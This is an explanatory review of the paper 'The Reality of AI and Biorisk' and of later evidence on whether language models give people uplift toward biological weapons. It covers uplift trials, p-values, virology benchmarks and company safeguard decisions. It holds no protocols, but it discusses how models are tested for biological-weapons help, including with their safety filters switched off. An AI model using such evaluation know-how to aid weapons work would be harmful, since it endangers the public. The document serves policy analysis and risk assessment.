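# Responses to "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" and Later Evidence on AI Uplift in Biology

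## What "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" claimed, and how its text changed

Biorisk is the risk that the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent or material harms people, animals or the environment. States have tried to limit it since at least the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Attacks by small groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, later made them worry about more than armies. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have also asked whether artificial intelligence could help someone succeed in a biological attack that would otherwise have failed.

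Two kinds of AI raise that question in different ways. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, reads and writes text and can explain a technical subject to a beginner. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, for example to predict the shape of a protein or to propose a new one. By 2024, a US executive order (no longer in force) had made biological threats a focus of model testing, the EU's AI Act had mentioned them in connection with general-purpose models, and several AI companies had begun to test their own models for biorisk.

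In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) asked whether the published evidence justified this attention, and mostly concluded that it did not. The review first appeared online in December 2024, and a revised version appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The lead author, Aidan Peppin, worked at the AI company Cohere and its research group, Cohere Labs. The twelve co-authors came from Cohere and Mistral AI, which both sell LLMs; from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Cambridge and Ashoka University in India; and from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British policy research institute.

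"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" assessed whether the threat models, or accounts of exactly how an AI model would lead to more harm, were sound, and whether the tests of those threat models were robust. It found the research young, often speculative and weak on method, and concluded that current LLMs and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk".

### Measuring what a model adds

Much of the paper depends on what counts as help. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. A chatbot's correct explanation of how laboratories grow bacteria does not by itself show uplift, because a textbook explains it too. Marginal risk, a related idea, is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as the internet, already allow. Measuring it requires an internet-only control group, which may search the web but not use the model.

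Peppin and colleagues also rely on the idea of a biorisk chain, in which an attack must get through every stage. Someone forms a malicious or reckless intention, turns it into a biological idea, then into data such as a genome, then into a live agent, which they must grow and test before they release it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in two chance of planning well and a one in a thousand chance of completing every later step. Its overall chance of success is one in two thousand. A model that made good planning certain would double this to one in a thousand, which is still small. The difficulty of the later steps therefore limits how much harm better information can do by itself, but the added risk is not zero. This calculation also assumes that the model doesn't help with the later steps. A model that also helped in the laboratory would improve the odds at several steps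 at once.

### Four early studies of language models

For LLMs, the review's evidence comes mainly from four studies, which the authors set side by side in a table.

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported a one-hour class exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people with no technical background in the life sciences asked chatbots, including GPT-4, to help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and gave guidance on acquiring them. Soice and colleagues inferred that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise had no control group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have done as well with a search engine. Soice and colleagues described it as a qualitative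 classroom exercise and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, compared attack planning with and without an LLM. Fifteen teams of three had seven weeks to write a plan for an attack in a fictional scenario. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eleven also had one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, and RAND combined the two scores into a viability score. In the main comparison, which covered twelve teams with a similar mix of skills, the eight with an LLM averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52. None of the 15 plans reached the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.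 Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM. The highest score went to a late-added team of people experienced with LLMs, and RAND attributed its result to diligent reading of the academic literature.

The largest of the four is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages from first idea to release, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts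 without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not save time, and scores for innovation were low in every group. OpenAI reported none of the differences as statistically significant.

The remaining entry is a short passage in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the technical document released with that model in 2024. Anthropic had some people answer harmful biological questions using Claude 3 and others using only internet search. With a version of the model without safeguards, Anthropic found "what we believe is a minor uplift" in accuracy and a drop in the time people spent. With safeguards on, neither measure changed. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a gain in accuracy above 25% would trigger closer review, and the gain stayed below that. The passage does not report the number of participants or a significance test.

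### "Not significant" and "no effect"

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the LLMs had no effect. RAND's p-value was 0.64, so if the LLMs had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about 64 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment.

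That is no evidence of an effect, and with only twelve teams it is also rather weak evidence against one. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. The test statistic they report implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better, so a real benefit of half a point is well within that range. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

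OpenAI's result came closer to statistical significance. When researchers run many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they usually hold each test to a stricter standard. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. No result in the study met the corrected threshold, but OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and so made no correction.

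The correction is defensible because OpenAI looked at many measures. But it guards against false alarms, and OpenAI itself argued that in a safety test a missed danger can do much more harm than a false alarm. The company interpreted its results as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". Peppin and colleagues report the study only as finding no statistically significant uplift, which is accurate but omits most of what makes it interesting. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already warned against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive and suggested using them to shape further research.

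In the caption of the review's table, Peppin and colleagues write that all the studies with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk due to LLMs". Only OpenAI's study fits that description, out of the three with such a comparison. RAND's average went down. For Claude 3, the same table lists "minor uplift" and adds that its statistical significance is unclear.

The table also has no column for safeguards, which may be its more serious gap. RAND's teams used models with their ordinary restrictions, and one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet. OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly and gave its students the standard version, and the experts gained more. Anthropic saw uplift only without safeguards. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this pattern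 to safeguards alone. For example, OpenAI's experts also knew far more biology than its students. Still, a test of a restricted chatbot partly measures the restrictions, so a finding of little uplift is weaker evidence about what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them.

### Why information may not be the bottleneck

Besides the table, Peppin and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot gave real help with information, an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical biological work). They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they knew of no study that had connected better information from an LLM to success at any later stage. They also quote a US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in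 January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet.

The original studies strengthen this argument. OpenAI found more dangerous material online than it had expected, including step-by-step methods, and noted that bioterrorism is still rare. If the information has been easy to find online for years and almost nobody has used it, something else is probably holding attackers back. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks over fifty years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

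This seems to be the best part of the paper, and it is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot which merely summarises the literature changes much. It is less reassuring about a model that can teach practical skill. If only 30,000 people can do something, a tool that doubled their number would matter a great deal. The four studies did not test whether LLMs could become such a tool, because participants gathered information, answered questions or wrote plans, and nobody attempted laboratory work.

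### The case on biological design tools

With design tools, the worry is instead that a malicious user might identify a new toxin or make an existing agent more dangerous. Peppin and colleagues give three main reasons for thinking this risk is limited.

One argument in "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" is that AI tools for biology still perform unevenly at the work they were built for. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Several studies found its predicted structures less useful for drug discovery than structures determined by experiment. The paper quotes the criticism that such models learn patterns and "know almost nothing about physics and chemistry". If trained pharmaceutical chemists struggle to turn a prediction into a working drug, a malicious user should struggle too.

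"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" also cites the limited supply of biological data. LLMs improved quickly because developers could collect enormous amounts of text, whereas biological data is expensive to produce and much of it is privately held. A tool without data on harmful agents is less able to help design one, and the paper predicts slower and more irregular progress than elsewhere in AI. The irregularity is only partly reassuring, because it also makes a sudden advance harder to foresee.

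The user also needs expertise, money and organisation to run the tool, judge its output and turn a design into something physical. This work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually gain from experience. "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" quotes veterans of the Soviet weapons programme on how complicated it is to produce a new bacterial strain, even with a state behind the work. It infers that the risk comes mostly from states and a small number of sophisticated users.

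These points are reasonable, but they rest more on the difficulty of the work than on measurement. A second table in the paper has a caption stating that AI tools do not overcome the barriers of skill and resources. Its contents come from a 2018 US National Academies report, which predates AlphaFold's breakthrough, and they describe the barriers without measuring how any AI tool affects them. The table rates the barrier as only medium for some categories. The paper found no known case of anyone misusing a biological design tool to cause harm, but it also found no experiment that tested whether someone could.

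### Recommendations and revisions

Peppin and colleagues end with three recommendations. They want researchers to analyse the whole biorisk chain instead of testing only what a model knows about biology. They want attention to go to models built or trained specifically for biological work, not to every general-purpose model. And they want policy to aim for more precise threat models and better experiments, with clear controls and realistic conditions, before weaker tests become mandatory. They also warn that it "would be irresponsible" to take the paper as dismissing the possibility that AI could increase biorisk, since such harms remain a future risk and future models will need continual assessment.

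"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" has changed since it first appeared, mainly in a short section on other threat models, which discusses whether LLMs might help with laboratory work itself. The second version, of 4 December 2024, cites OpenAI's published safety tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason at length before they answer. It quotes only the reassuring findings, that the models posed "limited risk", gave biology experts no new knowledge, and did not enable non-experts to create a threat, because that takes hands-on skills a model cannot replace. The third version, of 2 January 2025, adds a more worrying OpenAI finding, that o1 can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

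In the June 2025 conference version, the same section covers newer systems. Peppin and colleagues report that deep research, an OpenAI system, can help experts plan the operational side of reproducing a known threat, enough to reach the company's "medium" risk threshold. They quote Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "is starting to meet, or exceed, human performance" on several biology benchmarks, and its caution that such scores may not carry over to real-world ability. They also cite the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, as a possible way to study troubleshooting. They do not give its scores, although leading models had outscored most of the expert virologists who took it.

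Other edits are smaller. "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" now explains that it covers only two threat models because these come up most often in policy discussions and because one paper could not cover more of them thoroughly. Its recommendation on whole-chain analysis now includes drawing on expertise in biology and risk management.

The June 2025 abstract keeps the December 2024 conclusion, in the same words, that "current" LLMs and biological tools pose no immediate risk. The current models were different by then, but the table still listed the same four studies, of models from 2023 and early 2024. The new material is also hard to reconcile with the advice to concentrate on specialised biological models, since deep research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both general-purpose systems. A month before the conference, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on another general-purpose model, Claude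 Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to develop such weapons.

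## How biosecurity researchers, AI safety writers and policy bodies responded

Few people have responded directly to "The Reality of AI and Biorisk", and nobody seems to have published a full-length reply. Most works that name the paper do so only in a sentence or a citation. A larger number dispute the kind of argument it makes without naming it, and these contain most of the detailed criticism.

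### Works that name the paper

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed assessment of AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the most substantial use of the paper. Its biology section cites Peppin and colleagues three times. The first citation supports the view that novices would still struggle to get equipment and materials and to carry out complex procedures. The second supports the statement that the early uplift studies "have quickly become outdated". The third concerns how chat interfaces for biological design tools affect overall risk, which is unclear. The section does not repeat the paper's conclusion that current models pose no immediate risk.

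*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites the paper for the finding that AI models added no meaningful bioweapon risk beyond existing sources "as of late 2024". It then reports that models had since passed a virology milestone that experts had not expected until after 2030. The "late 2024" date is too late, since a US advisory commission reached the first finding in January 2024. A reader could easily think that someone had tested the models of late 2024 and found no meaningful added risk.

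*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a protein model and EU law, presents Peppin and colleagues as the sceptical side of the debate over biological tools. It slightly misstates their view, saying they consider today's tools "highly capable" but unlikely to add to real-world risk, when they had stressed how often the tools fall short at the work they were built for. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an experiment on computer-based biology tasks, cites Peppin and colleagues only in a long list of benchmarks and risk assessments.

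Peppin and colleagues give no search method in "The Reality of AI and Biorisk", so it isn't a systematic review in the usual sense. In a systematic review, researchers state where they searched, what terms they used, and how they decided which studies to keep, so that someone else can repeat the search. The four studies Peppin and colleagues included may well have been most of what existed, but nobody can check what they left out.

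### Small studies and old models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the samples in the RAND and OpenAI experiments small and potentially unrepresentative. *LLM Novice Uplift* also faults earlier studies for "extremely small sample sizes" and gives 8 to 10 participants as an example, although the RAND and OpenAI experiments were several times larger.

Peppin and colleagues can fairly reply that they had already acknowledged the small samples and noted that two of the four studies presented their findings as exploratory. Small samples also make positive results less reliable, so the criticism doesn't favour either side. But the paper's assessment claims more than null results from such small studies can support. It says the evidence suggests that LLM access "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of someone planning and conducting an attack, compared with the internet.

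The other complaint is that the models the paper covered were old. The paper was probably already out of date when it came out. Critics often say instead that events in 2025 overtook it within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic did become more worried about their own models in that period.

The *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition in Bengio's series, came out in January 2025, weeks after the review. It relied heavily on OpenAI's tests of o1. Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. o1 found errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy, up from 57% for an earlier model. On questions about one stage of an attack, o1 was 80% accurate, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The report concluded that the evidence suggested general-purpose AI "amplifies weapons risks" by helping both novices and experts.

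The two groups looked at much the same public record within about two months and reached different conclusions. Peppin and colleagues gave most weight to experiments that compared people with and without a model, while the January 2025 report gave more weight to what the newest model could do. The report's approach keeps up better with new releases, but a plan that evaluators like is a long way from a working weapon. The report acknowledged that nobody had publicly released an evaluation of how well novices do laboratory work under an LLM's instruction, which left the credibility of the risk open to "substantial debate".

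### What OpenAI's tests of o1-preview could rule out

The o1 models also show that a reassuring finding can rest on little evidence. Peppin and colleagues quoted the claim that these models could not replace the hands-on skills a non-expert would need, but OpenAI had not tested this in a laboratory. It was still developing a wet-lab test with Los Alamos National Laboratory and used three sets of multiple-choice questions in the meantime.

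A substitute test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task, which here is coaching a beginner through laboratory work, and the model clearly fails it. A model that can't do the easier task presumably can't do the harder one either, but a model that passes may or may not be able to do the real task.

The final version of o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about mistakes in standard laboratory procedures. Human experts who could search the internet had scored about 79%.

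The next set of questions, from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69%, and GPT-4o scored 67%. OpenAI did not publish a score for human experts, so it is impossible to tell whether 69% is poor or excellent.

Only Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about multi-step DNA experiments, showed a clear gap between the model and experts. The model scored 39% and experts about 60%, while random guessing would give 20%. But the experts had specialised software that the model lacked. FutureHouse, a research organisation, also wrote the puzzles to test whether AI could assist professional biologists with new research, so a model could do badly on them and still be useful to a beginner with a simpler job.

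One of the three tests therefore gave some reassurance, but it measured a different skill from the one in question. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that OpenAI did not assess how useful the models were to novices.

In OpenAI's defence, high scores would not have shown danger either, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and a beginner with a failed experiment has no such list. Tests of apparently similar skills also give different results. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), but got 17% and 7% on BioLP-bench, another test built around errors in laboratory protocols. With measurements like these, nobody knew whether the models would help novices, but OpenAI reported something closer to "no", and Peppin and colleagues repeated it.

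OpenAI deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning. It did so in September 2024, three months before the review first appeared. Readers could have found the weakness then, without later evidence.

### Whether practical skill can be written down

The reassuring view of AI biorisk relies heavily on the premise that biological weapons work requires tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this premise in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. In their abstract, they challenge "recent claims that current models pose minimal biosecurity risk" without naming who made them. Their criticism applies to the argument of Peppin and colleagues, whether or not they were responding to it.

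Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who synthesised explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They add that researchers have documented complicated laboratory procedures in writing. From these cases they draw up a list of "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words. They then question three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology task and judge that the models could guide a user through it accurately. They also argue that existing benchmarks overlook how much AI could help people who already have skills.

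RAND, which had also published the 2024 null result, released the final version in December 2025 as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. The paper warns that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security.

This is a good argument against treating tacit knowledge as a barrier no beginner can overcome, but a weaker argument about AI. The Norwegian case is a single example, chosen because the man succeeded, and it involved chemistry, where nothing has to be kept alive. He also succeeded without a language model. If determined amateurs could already learn such things from other sources in 2011, the internet-only baseline is higher than people assume, and a chatbot may add less risk. The dialogues show that models gave correct advice about a hard task, but not that a beginner could follow it or would have done worse with a search engine.

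### Who has to prove what

Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with a line from the astronomer Carl Sagan: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." This places the burden of proof on people who warn about AI and biology. It isn't obvious, though, which claim is extraordinary. It is fairly ordinary to say that a tool that explains science well might help people do science, but saying that it makes a mass-casualty attack much more likely is a bigger claim and needs more support.

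How much evidence is needed also depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs one unit and a successful attack would cost 100,000. The safeguard is worth having if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one in 100,000. No experiment with a few dozen volunteers could detect a change that small, so a government that waited for a statistically significant result would reject worthwhile safeguards. One objection is that this arithmetic can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough disaster, and that safeguards do harm when they hinder medical research.

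The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a further difficulty. Researchers who studied AI assistance with real weapons work could break national security laws or violate treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, so they mostly use harmless stand-in tasks. Governments also often classify the relevant data. Because the law restricts researchers from gathering the most direct evidence, the absence of that evidence is not very informative.

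Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the biorisk paper, and David Krueger is thanked in it for his comments.

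Casper and colleagues write about AI policy in general, but they criticise work by two co-authors of the biorisk paper: an article on evidence-based policy by Rishi Bommasani and others, and a book that Sayash Kapoor co-wrote. They also object that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. That objection doesn't apply to the biorisk paper, which lists its Cohere and Mistral affiliations on the first page. Their broader warning is still relevant, because companies that sell AI models benefit from calls for more evidence before regulation.

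The two papers are mostly compatible. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also calls for better evidence. Its advice against mandating assessments that lack rigour is harder to reconcile with their position, because weak tests may be the only ones available for a while. A sensible compromise is to require less evidence for milder rules. Requiring a company to publish what it tested needs much less justification than forbidding it to release a model. Bommasani's article is consistent with this approach, because it reserves the high standard for "highly committal" policy. He later co-wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how companies should report their chemical and biological tests.

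### General-purpose or specialised models

The advice to concentrate on models built for biology has held up worst, because it would have missed later changes in general-purpose models. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted that developers were connecting chatbots to biological design tools, but that using the two together still required technical knowledge. The next edition, in February 2026, described general-purpose agents that could operate specialised tools for less skilled users. It also reported that several companies, not only Anthropic, had added safeguards to their general-purpose models during 2025.

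The categories of biological models and general-purpose AI overlap. The 2026 edition counts some biological models as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to many tasks, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that EU regulators should do the same.

Peppin and colleagues could answer that their recommendation also covered LLMs trained or adapted to do well at tasks in the biorisk chain. That could include a chatbot that is good at virology, but a recommendation read that broadly would exclude very little. Their better defence is that specialised tools have fewer safeguards than general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. They were right to ask for more attention to such tools, but had much less reason to ask for it at the expense of general-purpose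 models.

### Sceptics, and the case for ordinary biosecurity

Some writers, including Mauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, still think the alarm is out of proportion. Others are more agnostic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* starts from the premise that it is hard to identify what stops biological attacks, and even harder to know whether AI is weakening it. This is a fair challenge to both camps, because high benchmark scores and failed experiments are both hard to interpret if nobody knows which barrier has kept attacks rare.

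Biosecurity specialists had made a related point before the review appeared. Peppin and colleagues cite a 2023 explainer by Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, when they argue that an attacker needs more than information. If most of the obstacles are physical, it makes sense to strengthen those.

That approach has support from people who disagree about AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting of experts that January. Participants said poor data and evaluations made it hard to set credible baselines, but many were confident they could reduce the risk now. They favoured several layers of defence: safeguards on AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring and incident response, and preparation to limit the damage if prevention fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds cleaner indoor air,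 broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better laboratory safety.

Most of these measures would be useful even if AI provided no uplift. A DNA company that checks its orders can catch a dangerous one whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. The dispute over uplift matters more for safeguards on AI models, which can also block legitimate researchers and are hard to justify if the models don't add to the risk.

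### What people close to the paper said later

The paper also thanks Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for comments, though nothing suggests that he shared its conclusion. In an interview recorded in January 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability. This was consistent with a report he co-wrote in 2024 on the near-term effects of AI on biological misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites that report for the view that chatbots make weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does, and Peppin and colleagues cite it for the worry that LLMs could help with laboratory troubleshooting.

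Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor are all listed as authors on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its biology section presents AI biorisk as a greater concern than the biorisk paper does, and all three were willing to put their names to that position. However, the report has many authors, so the section is poor evidence of what any one of them believes.

The series' warnings about AI and biological weapons had grown stronger, but not steadily. An October 2025 interim update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that AI "could soon assist" people to develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested", a more guarded position than the January edition's. The series went further in February 2026, reporting that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though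 larger studies would have to confirm this.

The 2026 edition retains much of the biorisk paper's caution. It describes substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the overall risk, and says it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the danger. It also leaves open whether AI mainly helps beginners or people with expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund a larger study of novices doing real tasks, but had not reported the results at the time of writing.

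## Whether virology tests and company reports contradict the paper

"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" makes a claim about risk, and a model can be very good at biology without adding much risk if something else stops people from acting on what they learn. People who think the paper was wrong usually point to one of two developments since 2025. Language models have outscored specialists on questions about practical virology, and the largest AI companies have released their strongest models with safeguards against biological weapons.

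### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

Many older biology benchmarks asked for facts that a student could look up. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, wanted to measure the kind of help a colleague gives when an experiment fails. Virologists learn much of how to troubleshoot experiments in lab meetings and informal conversations, and Peppin and colleagues treated such tacit knowledge as one of the main barriers to misuse.

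According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions for the test from their own laboratory work. Each question describes a problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and removed the ones they could answer, which left 322. It also left out some virology that it considered too hazardous.

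The VCT comes closer to measuring marginal risk than most benchmarks do, because its search-engine step keeps a model from getting credit for answers that a beginner could easily find online.

SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the specialities they had named, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Both scores look low partly because the marking is strict. In the format used for this comparison, a person or model has to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Random guessing on a list of five statements would succeed about once in 32 tries.

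SecureBio thinks the experts did so badly in their own fields because each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which individual virologists often miss. Models have learned from papers, patents and forum posts across the whole field, so they are good at reproducing a consensus. This seems plausible, but it also suggests some caution about the 94%, because a virologist whose own method works but differs from the agreed answer would lose marks.

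Some of the "current" models of December 2024, when the review first appeared, could already give better troubleshooting advice than a typical specialist, at least on SecureBio's test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed 75% of the virologists. Peppin and colleagues couldn't have known this, since SecureBio had not yet published the test.

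### Newer scores, and what a high score means

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on the VCT and about the same on a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. The expert average is now 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but lower on a molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological ability. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests and excluded refused questions from the score, so the 61% reflects the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

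It is hard to tell how much room for improvement is left. SecureBio had already noticed a few questions where models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so some of the remaining 39% may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

Most other biology benchmarks became too easy much sooner. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology testing that eight AI developers had published. By June 2025, models scored close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice biology tests, including much of LAB-Bench, the collection from which OpenAI had taken two of its three tests for o1-preview.

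Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench. The errors in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA, for instance, are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. They also examined the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and found that many resembled science quiz questions.

Even for the VCT, they argue, a low score is much stronger evidence that a model can't coach a beginner than a high score is that it can, which was also true of the tests OpenAI gave o1-preview. Suppose that a model which could coach a beginner would beat the experts 95% of the time, and that a model which couldn't would still beat them 60% of the time. Someone who first thought the two equally likely would put the chance that the model can coach a beginner at about 61% if it beat the experts, and about 11% if it didn't. The numbers are invented, but they show why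 years of rising scores have moved sceptics less than one might expect, even though the scores no longer provide the reassurance that low ones did.

SecureBio notes that the VCT covers standard methods and does not measure how hazardous a model is. It also raises the objection that a beginner may not know enough to ask a good question. It replies that tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner to the point of needing an experienced person's help. That may be right, but the VCT doesn't test it, because the experts who wrote the questions had already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant image and described what mattered. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their work, all said no, although almost all expected that a model this good would speed up their research considerably.

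### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4

Company decisions don't settle what the tests leave open. Companies have private results and can test their models without safeguards, but their thresholds also mostly concern capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) contrasts such thresholds with a risk threshold, which would set an unacceptable level of risk from the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can estimate that likelihood and severity reliably. Leading developers had instead converged on "non-expert uplift", meaning roughly that a model could give people without specialist training the knowledge and troubleshooting help they lack.

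In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that risk for every earlier model, but it called this step "precautionary and provisional" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Claude Opus 4. That is a weaker claim than finding that the model would help such people. Anthropic chose to add safeguards that might be unnecessary rather than risk leaving out ones that were needed.

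Anthropic's *System card* for the model lists about ten kinds of biology test, including virology questions, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial is the most relevant to the paper because it compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, a comparison Peppin and colleagues had asked for.

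People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Anthropic reported that those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, which is about 63%. That is a gain of 38 percentage points, and none of the four studies in the paper's table had found a gain close to that size.

Anthropic had also said that a fivefold improvement would indicate "significant additional risk". This puzzled Ho and Berg, because five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the threshold unless the control group scored 20% or less. Scores might instead go above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range or the marking scheme.

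Anthropic also expressed the fivefold threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this means the gain in score divided by the score of the people with the model. By that formula, a fivefold improvement gives 0.8 (1 − 1/5), and Claude Opus 4's result would give about 0.6. So the two versions of the threshold agree, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why risk would become significant at that point.

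Because of this, outsiders can't tell how close Claude Opus 4 came to the danger line or whether the line was set sensibly, though the 38-point gain could still be real. The trial also scored written plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how a gain on such a test translates to the real world, and said it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

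### OpenAI's "High" category

OpenAI reached a similar position two months later. Its High category covers models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In June 2025 the company warned that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject in many steps, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it was treating the launch as High in biology and chemistry and had activated the corresponding safeguards.

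OpenAI can treat a model as High without having shown that it meets the definition. It applied the category to GPT-5 in 2025 as a precaution, according to a page preserved by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' documents. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High.

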